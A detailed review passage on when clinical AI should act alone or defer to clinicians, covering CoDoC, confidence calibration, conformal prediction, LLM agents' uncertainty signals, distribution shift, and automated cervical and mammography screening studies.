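Researchers at Google and DeepMind built a version for hospitals that can't retrain their diagnostic AI, for regulatory or commercial reasons. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes this version, named CoDoC, for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. CoDoC wraps around an existing model and uses only that model's confidence score.

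To set up CoDoC, a hospital collects past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinician was more likely to be right at each score, and smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cancers don't skew them. It then defers at the scores where clinicians were more likely to be right. The hospital can also set how much missed disease counts relative to false alarms. A deferred case goes to a clinician who doesn't see the AI's answer, so CoDoC either acts alone or defers, and never pre-fills a suggestion.

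Because CoDoC doesn't look at the image, it can't distinguish between the two X-rays in the example above. It is closer to a confidence threshold set according to the clinicians' track record. Its smoothing helped when tuning data were scarce, but with plenty of data, an ordinary search for the best thresholds did about as well.

The main British test of CoDoC used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In Britain, two readers interpret every mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. In the United States, one reader does, and the team tested CoDoC there with a different manufacturer's AI.

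| Who decided | Cancers found | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| UK: two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| UK: AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| UK: CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| UK: CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| New York: one reader | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| New York: AI alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| New York: CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 96.7% | 90.9% |

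When CoDoC deferred to the normal British process, it found as many cancers as double reading and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, although the percentages in the table suggest about 20%. Deferring to a single reader took only 0.15 readings per woman. They describe this version too as more accurate than double reading, but it found 64.4% of the 414 cancers instead of 67.6%, or about 13 fewer.

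In the New York test, the AI was much worse than the radiologists, yet combining the two gave better results than the radiologists alone. CoDoC used the AI only for cases in which its score was informative. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about three percentage points.

The team tested CoDoC with five commercial AI products for tuberculosis screening, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka who had both a chest X-ray and a genetic sputum test. With three products, CoDoC reduced false alarms without losing a meaningful number of true cases. The other two didn't benefit because they already performed much better than the radiologists. CoDoC barely improved on them even when the team trained it on the test cases and let it choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. If clinicians aren't better than the AI at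 any level of confidence, deferring to them based on confidence can't improve accuracy.

All these results come from combining stored AI scores with past readings, and no radiologist worked with CoDoC. The British readers had made their decisions while going through ordinary lists, in which nearly every woman is healthy. A reader who received only the cases with doubtful AI scores would see more disease and fewer easy images, and might read differently. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings hypothetical when it announced the work, and Dvijotham and colleagues asked for prospective studies.

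Such a system is also hard to update. Once the AI handles a range of scores alone, clinicians stop giving opinions on those cases, so the hospital loses the data it needs to notice if clinicians have become better at them. The hospital could keep comparing clinicians with the AI by still sending them a random sample of these cases, though reviewing them would take time.

Later medical work has applied the idea to other tasks. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that judges liver scarring from scans. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring. A decision model that chose between them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey, describes a language model that defers uncertain cases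 to the clinician with a short text giving the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. This falls between deferring and pre-filling, because the clinician gets no proposed answer but does get a text that could steer her.

Learning-to-defer theory now extends beyond a single, unchanging expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods for choosing among several experts, handling missing records of their decisions and controlling how much work each one gets. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a group of experts that changes over time, as hospital staff do.

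### Adding clinical context

Learned deferral leaves out much of what a doctor would want to know before trusting an answer. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) object that CoDoC treats all decisions as equally critical, when some need a human however confident the AI is. They propose "delegation criteria" for deciding whether the AI, the clinician, or both together should handle each case. The criteria cover the type of task, the clinical context, how critical the decision is, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of the AI and of clinicians.

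Their example is COBIx, an AI that classifies biopsies from the large bowel as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. These biopsies make up about a tenth of a pathology laboratory's requests, and 30–40% of them are normal. The proposed workflow runs roughly as follows:

1. If the slide is blurred, folded or contains the wrong tissue, a pathologist reads it.
2. If the patient has had a transplant, or the doctor suspects a disease that COBIx can't recognise, a pathologist reads it.
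3. If COBIx is not confident, a pathologist reads it and may ask to see the prediction.
4. If COBIx is confident that the biopsy is abnormal, a pathologist reads it with the prediction on display.
5. If COBIx is confident that the biopsy is normal but the endoscopist saw something abnormal in the bowel, a pathologist reads it.
6. If COBIx is confident that the biopsy is normal and the endoscopy was normal too, the AI reports it alone.

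Unlike Impetus, COBIx would act alone only on normal biopsies, the kind of result that pathologists using Impetus tended to recheck in full.

A hospital with good data could replace the endoscopy rule by building the endoscopy result into the AI's confidence score. Suppose COBIx is 98% confident that a biopsy is normal, which is odds of 49 to 1. Suppose also that endoscopists see something abnormal in 80% of diseased bowels and 8% of healthy ones, and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's. An abnormal endoscopy then divides the odds by ten, and the probability that the biopsy is normal falls to 83%. A normal endoscopy raises it to 99.6%. With the thresholds from the worked example, the AI would have pre-filled at 98% but could act alone at 99.6%, so context can justify more autonomy as well as less.

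For rarer circumstances, such as a transplant, nobody is likely to have enough cases to estimate the probabilities, so a written rule is the practical choice. But rules cover only the exceptions somebody thought of, and a transplant rule fails if the request form doesn't mention the transplant. Each rule also takes cases away from the AI. Jia and colleagues present a design but no test of it, so nobody knows how many biopsies would reach the last step or how many errors would get through. Three of the researchers have ties to Histofy, which two of them co-founded.

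They acknowledge two other drawbacks. The biopsies that the AI would report alone are the quickest for a pathologist to read, so removing 30% of the cases saves much less than 30% of the work. Trainees learn what normal tissue looks like from these easy cases, and a pathologist who rarely sees a normal biopsy may come to expect disease and diagnose it too often.

### A formula for trust

Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, tried adding something different to confidence. They started from the hypothesis that an AI which explains itself well might be safer at 65% confidence than an opaque one at 75%. Their trust score is

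T = 0.60C + 0.24E + 0.16S

where C is confidence, E is the quality of the explanation and S is its agreement with medical guidelines, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI may issue its prediction without review if T reaches a threshold of 0.5 + 0.2(1 − E). A good explanation therefore counts twice, because it raises the score and lowers the bar. In the tests, a model with an E of 0.25 needed about 81% confidence to pass, while one with an E of 0.40 needed about 70%. Passing gave a prediction only the right to appear as a recommendation within supervised care, so "autonomy" is a strong word for it.

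The team tested the formula on records of intensive-care patients. The main task was to predict whether a patient would stay longer than 72 hours, and the model got 222 of 1,000 held-out cases wrong. The formula passed 765 predictions, including 141 of the errors. Choosing the top 765 predictions by confidence alone let through 140 errors. The two methods gave the same result in 99.4% of cases, and when the team re-estimated the formula's weights from data, all the weight went to confidence.

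The formula added nothing because E and S depended mostly on the template that generated the explanation and hardly varied from one patient to the next. In one model, a small change in how the software filled in missing values raised E from 0.30 to 0.40 and the share of predictions that passed from 52% to 60%. Three physicians' ratings of 50 explanations also showed no clear relationship with E. These ratings are weak evidence against the idea, because the explanations contained mistakes, such as Fahrenheit temperatures labelled as Celsius, and the physicians knew how each case had turned out.

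A better measure of explanations might do more, but it would have to identify errors that confidence misses. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer could make matters worse. Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and suggested using transparency to decide how many errors a whole system may make, and confidence to decide individual cases.

A hospital can also set the confidence threshold more strictly. It chooses an error budget, such as 10%, and uses a sample of its own cases to find the lowest threshold at which it can be 95% certain that the error rate among passed predictions stays within the budget. If no threshold qualifies, every case goes to a person. In tests on predicting death in hospital, 86–97% of predictions passed at a 10% budget. For long stays, an average of only 15% of the main model's predictions passed at a 20% budget, and no threshold qualified in half of the trial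 runs.

The result for deaths is less impressive than it looks because only about one patient in ten died, and a program that predicted survival for everybody would be wrong about 10% of the time. The budget also counts a missed death and a false alarm equally, so a hospital would need a separate budget for each, for the same reason it might need separate thresholds.

### Earning autonomy task by task

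All the rules so far apply to single cases. Another view is that an AI should be allowed to act in each kind of task only after it has been shown to be reliable there. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* proposes three levels. At the lowest, the system only monitors and raises alerts. With evidence of reliability, it may make recommendations, which people review. It may take part directly only after convincing evidence of safe behaviour, and then only in narrowly defined uses under continued supervision. Utah's scheme for AI prescribing, discussed later, also relaxes physicians' review in phases.

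Thresholds can fail when a model is confidently wrong about a whole class of patients. Reviewing every answer for a while gives people a chance to discover such errors. But the proposal doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and its measures, such as the share of outputs that reviewers change, haven't been tested yet.

In the worked example, acting alone makes sense when the risk of error is below 1.4%. To show at the usual 95% confidence level that an AI's average error rate is that low, a hospital would need about 210 correct answers in a row for each task. If errors were ten times as harmful, it would need about 2,100 per task.

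A low override rate can be misleading grounds for giving an AI more autonomy, because the rate also falls when clinicians rely on the AI too much and miss more of its errors. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians miss 30% of its errors, they override it in 7% of cases. If they start to miss 60%, they override it in only 4%, and the AI appears to have improved. To avoid this, a hospital would have to compare the AI's answers with something other than the clinician's decision, such as a biopsy result or an independent second reading.

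Staged autonomy and thresholds can work together. The stage would determine whether the AI may act alone in a task, and the threshold would then determine in which cases it does. But the evidence for granting autonomy applies only to the version of the model that produced it. Jia and colleagues want the delegation criteria reviewed after every update, and an AI that is updated every few months might never accumulate enough evidence for the highest level.

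## Can a model's confidence be trusted to decide when it should act?

A rule such as "act alone above 98.6%" works as intended only if answers given with 98.6% confidence are right about 98.6% of the time, and likewise for higher levels. To check a model's calibration, researchers take cases with known answers, group them by the model's stated confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The figures below are for an invented model and 1,000 cases.

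| Average stated confidence | Cases | Right answers | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 66 | 66% | 6 points |
| 80% | 200 | 164 | 82% | 2 points |
| 90% | 300 | 273 | 91% | 1 point |
| 99% | 400 | 384 | 96% | 3 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − confidence|

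Here it comes to 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.5 percentage points, or 0.025, which is a good score. Over all 1,000 cases, average confidence (88.6%) almost equals accuracy (88.7%).

But the AI acts alone only on the cases in the bottom row. If its 99% confidence were accurate, it would make 4 errors there, but it makes 16, so it is right 96% of the time. At that accuracy, given the costs in the previous section, it should only pre-fill the answers rather than act alone.

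The bottom row can also hide a group of patients for whom the model is less accurate. Suppose 40 of its 400 patients are over 85 and the model is right about 31 of them, or 78%. It is then right about 98% of the others, but the table alone doesn't show this difference.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was too cautious on average but appeared overconfident in one kind of case. In most test conditions, it was right every time with a confidence of 75–85%. When a case mixed signs of Alzheimer's disease with signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are too few for a reliable rate, but an average over all conditions would have hidden even a much larger failure.

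Good calibration is also not enough. A model that gave all 1,000 cases a confidence of 88.7% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone choose between them. The model that Yu and colleagues used to predict long stays in intensive care had an ECE of only 0.029, and the predictions that passed their gate were right 81.6% of the time at an average confidence of 82.0%. Most of the model's errors still passed, because its confidence was seldom high and the gate accepted predictions with only moderate confidence.

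A confidence score therefore also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A model can be uncertain because the case is ambiguous (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because it has seen too few cases like it (*epistemic* uncertainty). In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026), one patient had the classic symptoms of early appendicitis but a normal scan. Any doctor, however experienced, would hesitate over that patient. A model that has never seen a transplant patient, on the other hand, may be unsure about a case that a transplant physician would find easy. In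 *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) note that more training data should reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. The prescribing clinicians they surveyed wanted to see different things in the two situations, as a later section describes.

Missing information about the patient doesn't fit neatly into either category. More training would not help, but a blood test might.

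The more dangerous problem is a model that was trained on too few similar cases but still gives a high confidence. An image classifier gives each diagnosis on its list a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The conversion uses only the differences between scores. With two possible diagnoses, raw scores of 6 and 1 give 99.3% for the first, and so do scores of 1 and −4, even if the lower scores mean that the image doesn't look much like either diagnosis. If the patient has a disease that isn't on the list, the probabilities still add up to 100%, and a wrong diagnosis may get nearly all of it.

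Models also learn shortcuts. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* warns that a system may appear to recognise tumour biology when it has learned to identify the hospital or scanner that produced the image. If most scans from one machine in the training data came from very sick patients, the model may predict with high confidence that a healthy patient scanned on a similar machine is sick.

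### Where a confidence score comes from

| Source | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | The model's own probability for its answer, from a single run | Nothing, unless someone has checked its calibration on similar patients |
| Disagreement | Several models, or repeated runs of one model, answer the same case | Nothing, since they may all make the same mistake |
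| Stated confidence | A language model writes a number when asked how sure it is | Nothing, and the number depends on how the model uses the scale |
| Conformal prediction | Past cases set a cut-off, and the program lists every answer above it | The list includes the right answer at a chosen rate, on average, if new patients are like the past ones |

A model's output probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, but they tend to be too high. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* cites work by Guo and colleagues showing that modern neural networks are systematically overconfident, and notes that any rule based on their probabilities inherits the error. It describes groups of separately trained models as a stronger source of confidence estimates, though they often take too much computation to train and run.

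A language model assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that it produces, so designers can measure its confidence by the probability of its answer or by asking it for a number. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 2,487 US medical exam questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Token probabilities did better for every model, but only slightly for GPT-4o, the best model (0.09 versus 0.10). Some companies also don't give users access to the token probabilities of their newer models.

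Any model's confidence can be estimated by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how consistent its answers are. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* asked models about each case 20 times. For Gemini 3 Pro, the consistency measure had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.119, compared with 0.208 for the confidence the model stated the first time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 0.266 and 0.340, so repetition reduced the error but left it very large.

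Conformal prediction is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. A hospital takes, say, 1,000 past cases and looks up the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis in each. It then finds the cut-off that 90% of these probabilities meet or exceed, perhaps 15%. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%, such as appendicitis at 70% and diverticulitis at 20%. In the long run, the list will contain the true diagnosis for about 90% of patients, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

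The 90% is an average over all lists, so lists with only one diagnosis may be right less often. If 600 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis and 400 get two, the lists could be right for 85% of the first group and 97.5% of the second, and the average would still be 90%. In that case, an AI allowed to act alone whenever the list has only one diagnosis would act on the wrong diagnosis for 15% of those patients.

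An average can also hide poor results for some groups of patients. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that predictions of the course of Alzheimer's disease missed their target for high-risk patients but met it overall, because results were better for the majority, whose cases were easier to predict. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports the same problem in several clinically important groups in American hospital records. A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each group, but it needs enough past cases in each one. With corrections of this kind, the predictions in the Alzheimer's study met the target for most high-risk groups but not for the rarest, some of which had fewer than 20 past cases.

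The guarantee also requires *exchangeability*, which means, roughly, that new patients could have come from the same pool as past ones. The certified error limit that Yu and colleagues tested also requires it. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) says that when several centres pool brain imaging data, differences in scanner strength and manufacturer systematically break this assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) says that a change in how common each disease is can also break it, even if the images look the same.

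### The on-premise agents study

Zhang and colleagues compared several of these signals in a medical *agent*, a language model that can take a series of steps on its own. The agent runs on a hospital's own computers, so patient data stay in the hospital. It questions the patient, requests examinations and test results, and then admits the patient with one diagnosis and an explanation.

The main test used 551 cases from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston. Every patient had one of seven conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. A second language model played the patient, using the complaint and history in the chart. The agent could take up to ten turns. When it asked for a blood test or a scan report, the software returned what the record contained.

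The team ran each encounter five times from the beginning. They measured *consistency* by converting the five final diagnoses into numerical representations of their meaning and comparing how similar they were, so "acute appendicitis" and "appendicitis" would count as close. They also calculated an internal probability from the tokens of the diagnosis and counted hedging words such as "possibly".

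The agent got 499 of the 551 cases right. Consistency separated right from wrong diagnoses better than internal probability did (AUC 0.860 versus 0.747).

| Rule for acting alone | Cases kept | Accuracy on those cases | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of at least 0.90 | 272 (49.4%) | 98.9% | 3 |
| Internal probability of at least 0.98 | about 124 (22.5%) | 97.6% | about 3 |

Both rules let about three errors through, but the consistency rule left more than twice as many cases to the agent. The difference in accuracy is less certain, because three errors in 272 cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The other 279 cases would have gone to a clinician, including 49 of the agent's 52 errors and 230 cases it had got right.

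No clinician reviewed those 279 cases. Zhang and colleagues simulated the division of work by applying the threshold to finished runs and counting the errors on each side. This was a sensible first step, since it would be dangerous to let an untested agent diagnose real patients without review. But it shows only that the threshold assigned the errors to clinician review, not that clinicians would have caught them. The five runs would also be awkward in practice, because a patient who had already told her story would not be starting afresh.

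The team then tested the agent with poor evidence by removing the complaint and history from the simulated patient's instructions, so the patient had to make up its symptoms. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency also fell sharply, and its AUC rose slightly to 0.875. Internal probability hardly changed, and for pneumonia it rose as accuracy fell. A threshold on internal probability would have kept letting the agent act with much less evidence.

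Repeated runs don't expose an error the model makes every time. In a test with a different language model on 990 harder cases from published case reports, consistency had an AUC of only 0.719. The strictest useful threshold kept 32.0% of cases, and the agent was right in 89.9% of those. The agent sometimes settled on a familiar diagnosis and repeated it, such as multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland.

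Some of the apparent errors were not really errors. In one case the agent repeatedly diagnosed an inflamed piece of fat on the bowel, as the radiologist had, but the hospital's coding system had no code for this and the record said diverticulitis. In others, only tests done later in the hospital stay revealed the correct diagnosis.

The threshold of 0.90 is not a probability, and other hospitals can't simply copy it. Seven errors passed the threshold with three runs instead of five, and only one passed with ten. At a threshold of 0.85, changing the software that compares the diagnoses raised the share of cases kept from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. Five runs take about five times as much computing as one. The agent was less accurate for older patients than for younger adults, so a single threshold may not be equally safe for both.

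### Do language models know when they are wrong?

The best models' stated confidence is fairly well calibrated on ordinary exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 2,000 medical multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

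| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but overconfident. The averages again hid large differences, with a mean ECE across models of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Both figures are probably a little too high, because chance differences in a sample of 100 questions produce some calibration error even in a perfectly calibrated model.

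Other tests are less encouraging. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5. Such a relationship is hard to detect if a model rates nearly every answer as highly certain, but those ratings would also be of little use for setting a threshold. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, on blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost equal Brier scores (0.104 and 0.109) but ECEs of 0.251 and 0.083, a difference that a designer would have missed by comparing only the Brier scores.

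Exam questions always include the right answer and all the necessary facts, but real cases often don't. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right option in 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040 on the original questions, chose the new option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time.

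This test is a little unfair, because the questions still contained enough information and only the right option was missing. GPT-5 often answered when it shouldn't have, but its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%. Handing over cases below 80% confidence would have stopped about three-quarters of its wrong answers, but fewer than a third of GPT-4o's.

Models are also too ready to answer in more realistic tests. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 systems, including ones using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 750 questions that required investigating real patient records. One question is whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". If the record has only one normal blood test from those 48 hours, the right answer is "lack of data", because the patient could have got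 worse later. If the patient is already on dialysis, the usual criteria don't apply and the answer is "medically ambiguous".

The best system got 76.1% of the verdicts right. All 16 systems were more likely to give a definite answer when they should have held back than to hold back when the record supported an answer. The reference verdicts came mostly from agreement between three language models, two of which powered systems in the test. These verdicts matched a clinician's in 64 of 70 checked cases.

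In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the last message in 50 health conversations and asked four models to reply. A good reply would acknowledge that something was missing. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, also a physician, rated a sample of 50 replies and judged 54% appropriate by majority vote. Language models rating the same replies approved about 76%. The sample was small, and 14 of the 33 different messages in it could still be answered after the cut. Even so, studies that use language models as judges may make other models look more cautious than they are.

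### After a change of hospital, scanner or population

When a model moves to a new hospital, its ranking of patients may remain more accurate than its probabilities. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from another area. The model still ranked patients well, with an AUC close to 0.90, but only 61 patients had the outcome for every 100 it predicted. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.304. At that slope, if two patients' predicted odds differ by a factor of 100, their actual odds differ by a factor of about 4.

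The ranking sometimes fails too. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* moved a model from one public collection of eye photographs to another. The model then detected 35.0% of serious cases, down from 92.7%, and its AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.795.

Conformal prediction did no better in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which tested kidney disease models on a new population. The lists of possible answers should have included the right one for 90% of patients. They did so for 97% in the original data, but for only 22–25% in the new population. Two of the models gave almost every patient a single answer, so if they had been allowed to act alone whenever they did this, they would have been wrong about roughly three-quarters of the patients.

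Moving a model to new hospitals does not always go this badly. Yu and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in one hospital and tested it on patients from about 200 others. At nearly the same confidence cut-off, 90.6% of predictions passed in the new hospitals, compared with 85.4% in the original one. The error rate among those predictions was 6.1%, compared with 5.7%. However, deaths were rare in both groups, so the result is again less impressive than it looks.

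### Recalibration and monitoring

To recalibrate a model, a hospital compares the model's confidence with the results in local cases and adjusts the scale. In the table at the start of this section, it would replace 99% with 96%. If true diagnoses are hard to get, the hospital can make a cruder correction. *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* used a linear formula to adjust its scores for each new hospital. The formula relied on an estimate of the average risk at that hospital, based on ordinary clinical information instead of expensive genetic tests.

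Recalibration can change the confidence a model reports, but it normally doesn't change how the model ranks patients. A sick patient and a healthy one who had the same score before will still have the same score afterwards. This is probably why recalibration only partly helped the eye model. Its agreement with the reference grades (where 1 is perfect) had dropped from 0.873 to 0.455, and recalibration with local cases raised it only to 0.583. If a model's scores are too high for one group of patients and too low for another, applying the same correction to everyone won't fix both errors.

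Calibration must also be rechecked as patients and treatments change, and *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool can ever count as fully validated. *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring* adds that recalibration creates a new version of the model, which would have to requalify for autonomous use.

Monitoring works best for large failures. If the share of a hospital's conformal lists that included the correct diagnosis fell from 97% to 22%, the hospital would notice within a few dozen cases. But it would need to know the correct diagnoses, which may take months to arrive. For cases the AI handles alone, they may come only from checking a random sample.

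Small changes are much harder to see. Suppose an AI's error rate when acting alone doubles from 1% to 2%. In a random sample of 200 cases, a hospital would expect four errors instead of two. But it would find four or more about one time in seven even if the error rate had stayed at 1%.

Watching the AI's confidence is quicker, because it doesn't require knowing the true diagnoses. However, LaRocco and colleagues point out that a rise in total uncertainty could mean either that the model is getting worse or that the patients are harder to diagnose. If the model is confidently wrong, uncertainty may not rise at all. The internal probability of Zhang's agent, for example, changed little when its accuracy fell by 20 percentage points.

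## What happens when AI reads the clear images without a clinician?

Screening is the most tempting use for an AI that acts alone. About 994 of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer turn out not to have it, yet many European programmes have two radiologists read every woman's images. An AI that reliably recognised half of the normal images would remove nearly half of the radiologists' reading.

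The cancers it missed would be hard to notice, though. If an AI wrongly flags a healthy woman, further tests usually clear her within weeks, but if it files a woman with cancer as normal, nobody looks again until she notices a lump or comes to her next screening, often two years later.

### Cervical smears

Laboratories have been allowed to leave some cervical smears to a machine since the 1990s. A smear slide holds thousands of cells, and a cytoscreener searches them for the few that might turn into cancer. NeoPath's AutoPap scanned slides and ranked them by how abnormal they looked. FDA records show that the US regulator first approved AutoPap in 1995, as a quality-control system. The FDA approved it for primary screening in 1998, after a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear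 Screening*.

The approval statement, reproduced in Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, let AutoPap mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. In effect, the FDA capped the share of slides AutoPap could clear instead of setting a confidence level. The approval excluded slides the laboratory had designated high risk. AutoPap also had to select at least 15% of slides for a second manual reading, but this was mainly a check on the cytoscreeners, who had already read those slides once.

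The best test of the idea came from Manchester and used FocalPoint, AutoPap's successor. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reported on samples from 72,837 women, two-thirds of which had both a manual and a machine-assisted reading. FocalPoint marked 22% of its slides "no further review", and these included only 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+ (moderate or severe precancerous change, or cancer). A slide marked this way was about a seventh as likely as the average slide to come from a woman with detected CIN2+.

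The machines did less well as assistants. For the slides that people still read, the machines showed the cytoscreener only the most suspicious areas. Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormal cells but the cytoscreener had failed to recognise them. Cytoscreeners read 60–80% more slides a day this way but found the work more monotonous.

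Kitchener and colleagues recommended against assisted reading. They judged "no further review" very reliable and expected it to save staff time, even if laboratories kept a rapid manual check for quality control. LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples* reports that Britain's screening programme then approved "no further review". The 3.1% is a minimum, however. Women were generally examined further only after an abnormal reading, so the trial could not count disease that both the machine and the manual reader had missed.

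*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a newer study of 0.7 million women, reports that cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the smears that the AI had classified as normal. This figure is more impressive but less informative, because about 95% of the Manchester smears were negative, and a program that called all of them normal would have been right about 95% of the time.

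Current British plans keep people involved. IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists, describes a model in which AI-assisted digital cytology cuts the average time per slide from 12.9 to 4.0 minutes. Experts would still make the final diagnosis, according to the British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology*.

### Splitting mammograms by confidence

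*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated dividing the work between an AI and radiologists using two thresholds. The AI scored each mammogram from 0 to 1. It classified images below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper threshold as suspicious, and left the rest to a radiologist. As with CoDoC, the score alone determined who made the decision.

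The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data. The table compares three settings of the lower threshold, with the upper one unchanged.

| Who decided | Cancers found | Women without cancer cleared | Examinations the AI filed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI, all cases | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
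| Split, cautious setting | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
| Split, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Split, loose setting | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |

The AI did worse than a radiologist when it decided every case, but splitting the work between them gave better results than either alone. The extra cancers came from images scored above the upper threshold, where the AI caught tumours that one radiologist had missed. Filing images as normal saves work and avoids some false alarms, but it can't find extra cancers, and looser settings miss more of them.

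Two features of the simulation favour the AI. The only cancers in the test set were those that the screening programme had found, so double reading would have scored 100% by definition, and tumours that both radiologists had overlooked didn't count. The simulation also treated every confident output as final, so it didn't include any human response to the AI. Leibig and colleagues intended a more cautious use, in which the software would present a pre-filled normal report and a radiologist would confirm it. The German company Vara, which sells the system, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

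### PRAIM: a "normal" tag that radiologists still check

Vara's software then went into routine use at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose whether to use the AI viewer.

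The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious examinations, about 1.5% of the total, the radiologist read the images first, and a "safety net" warning appeared only if she reported them as normal. The warning showed the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The AI offered no prediction on the remaining examinations.

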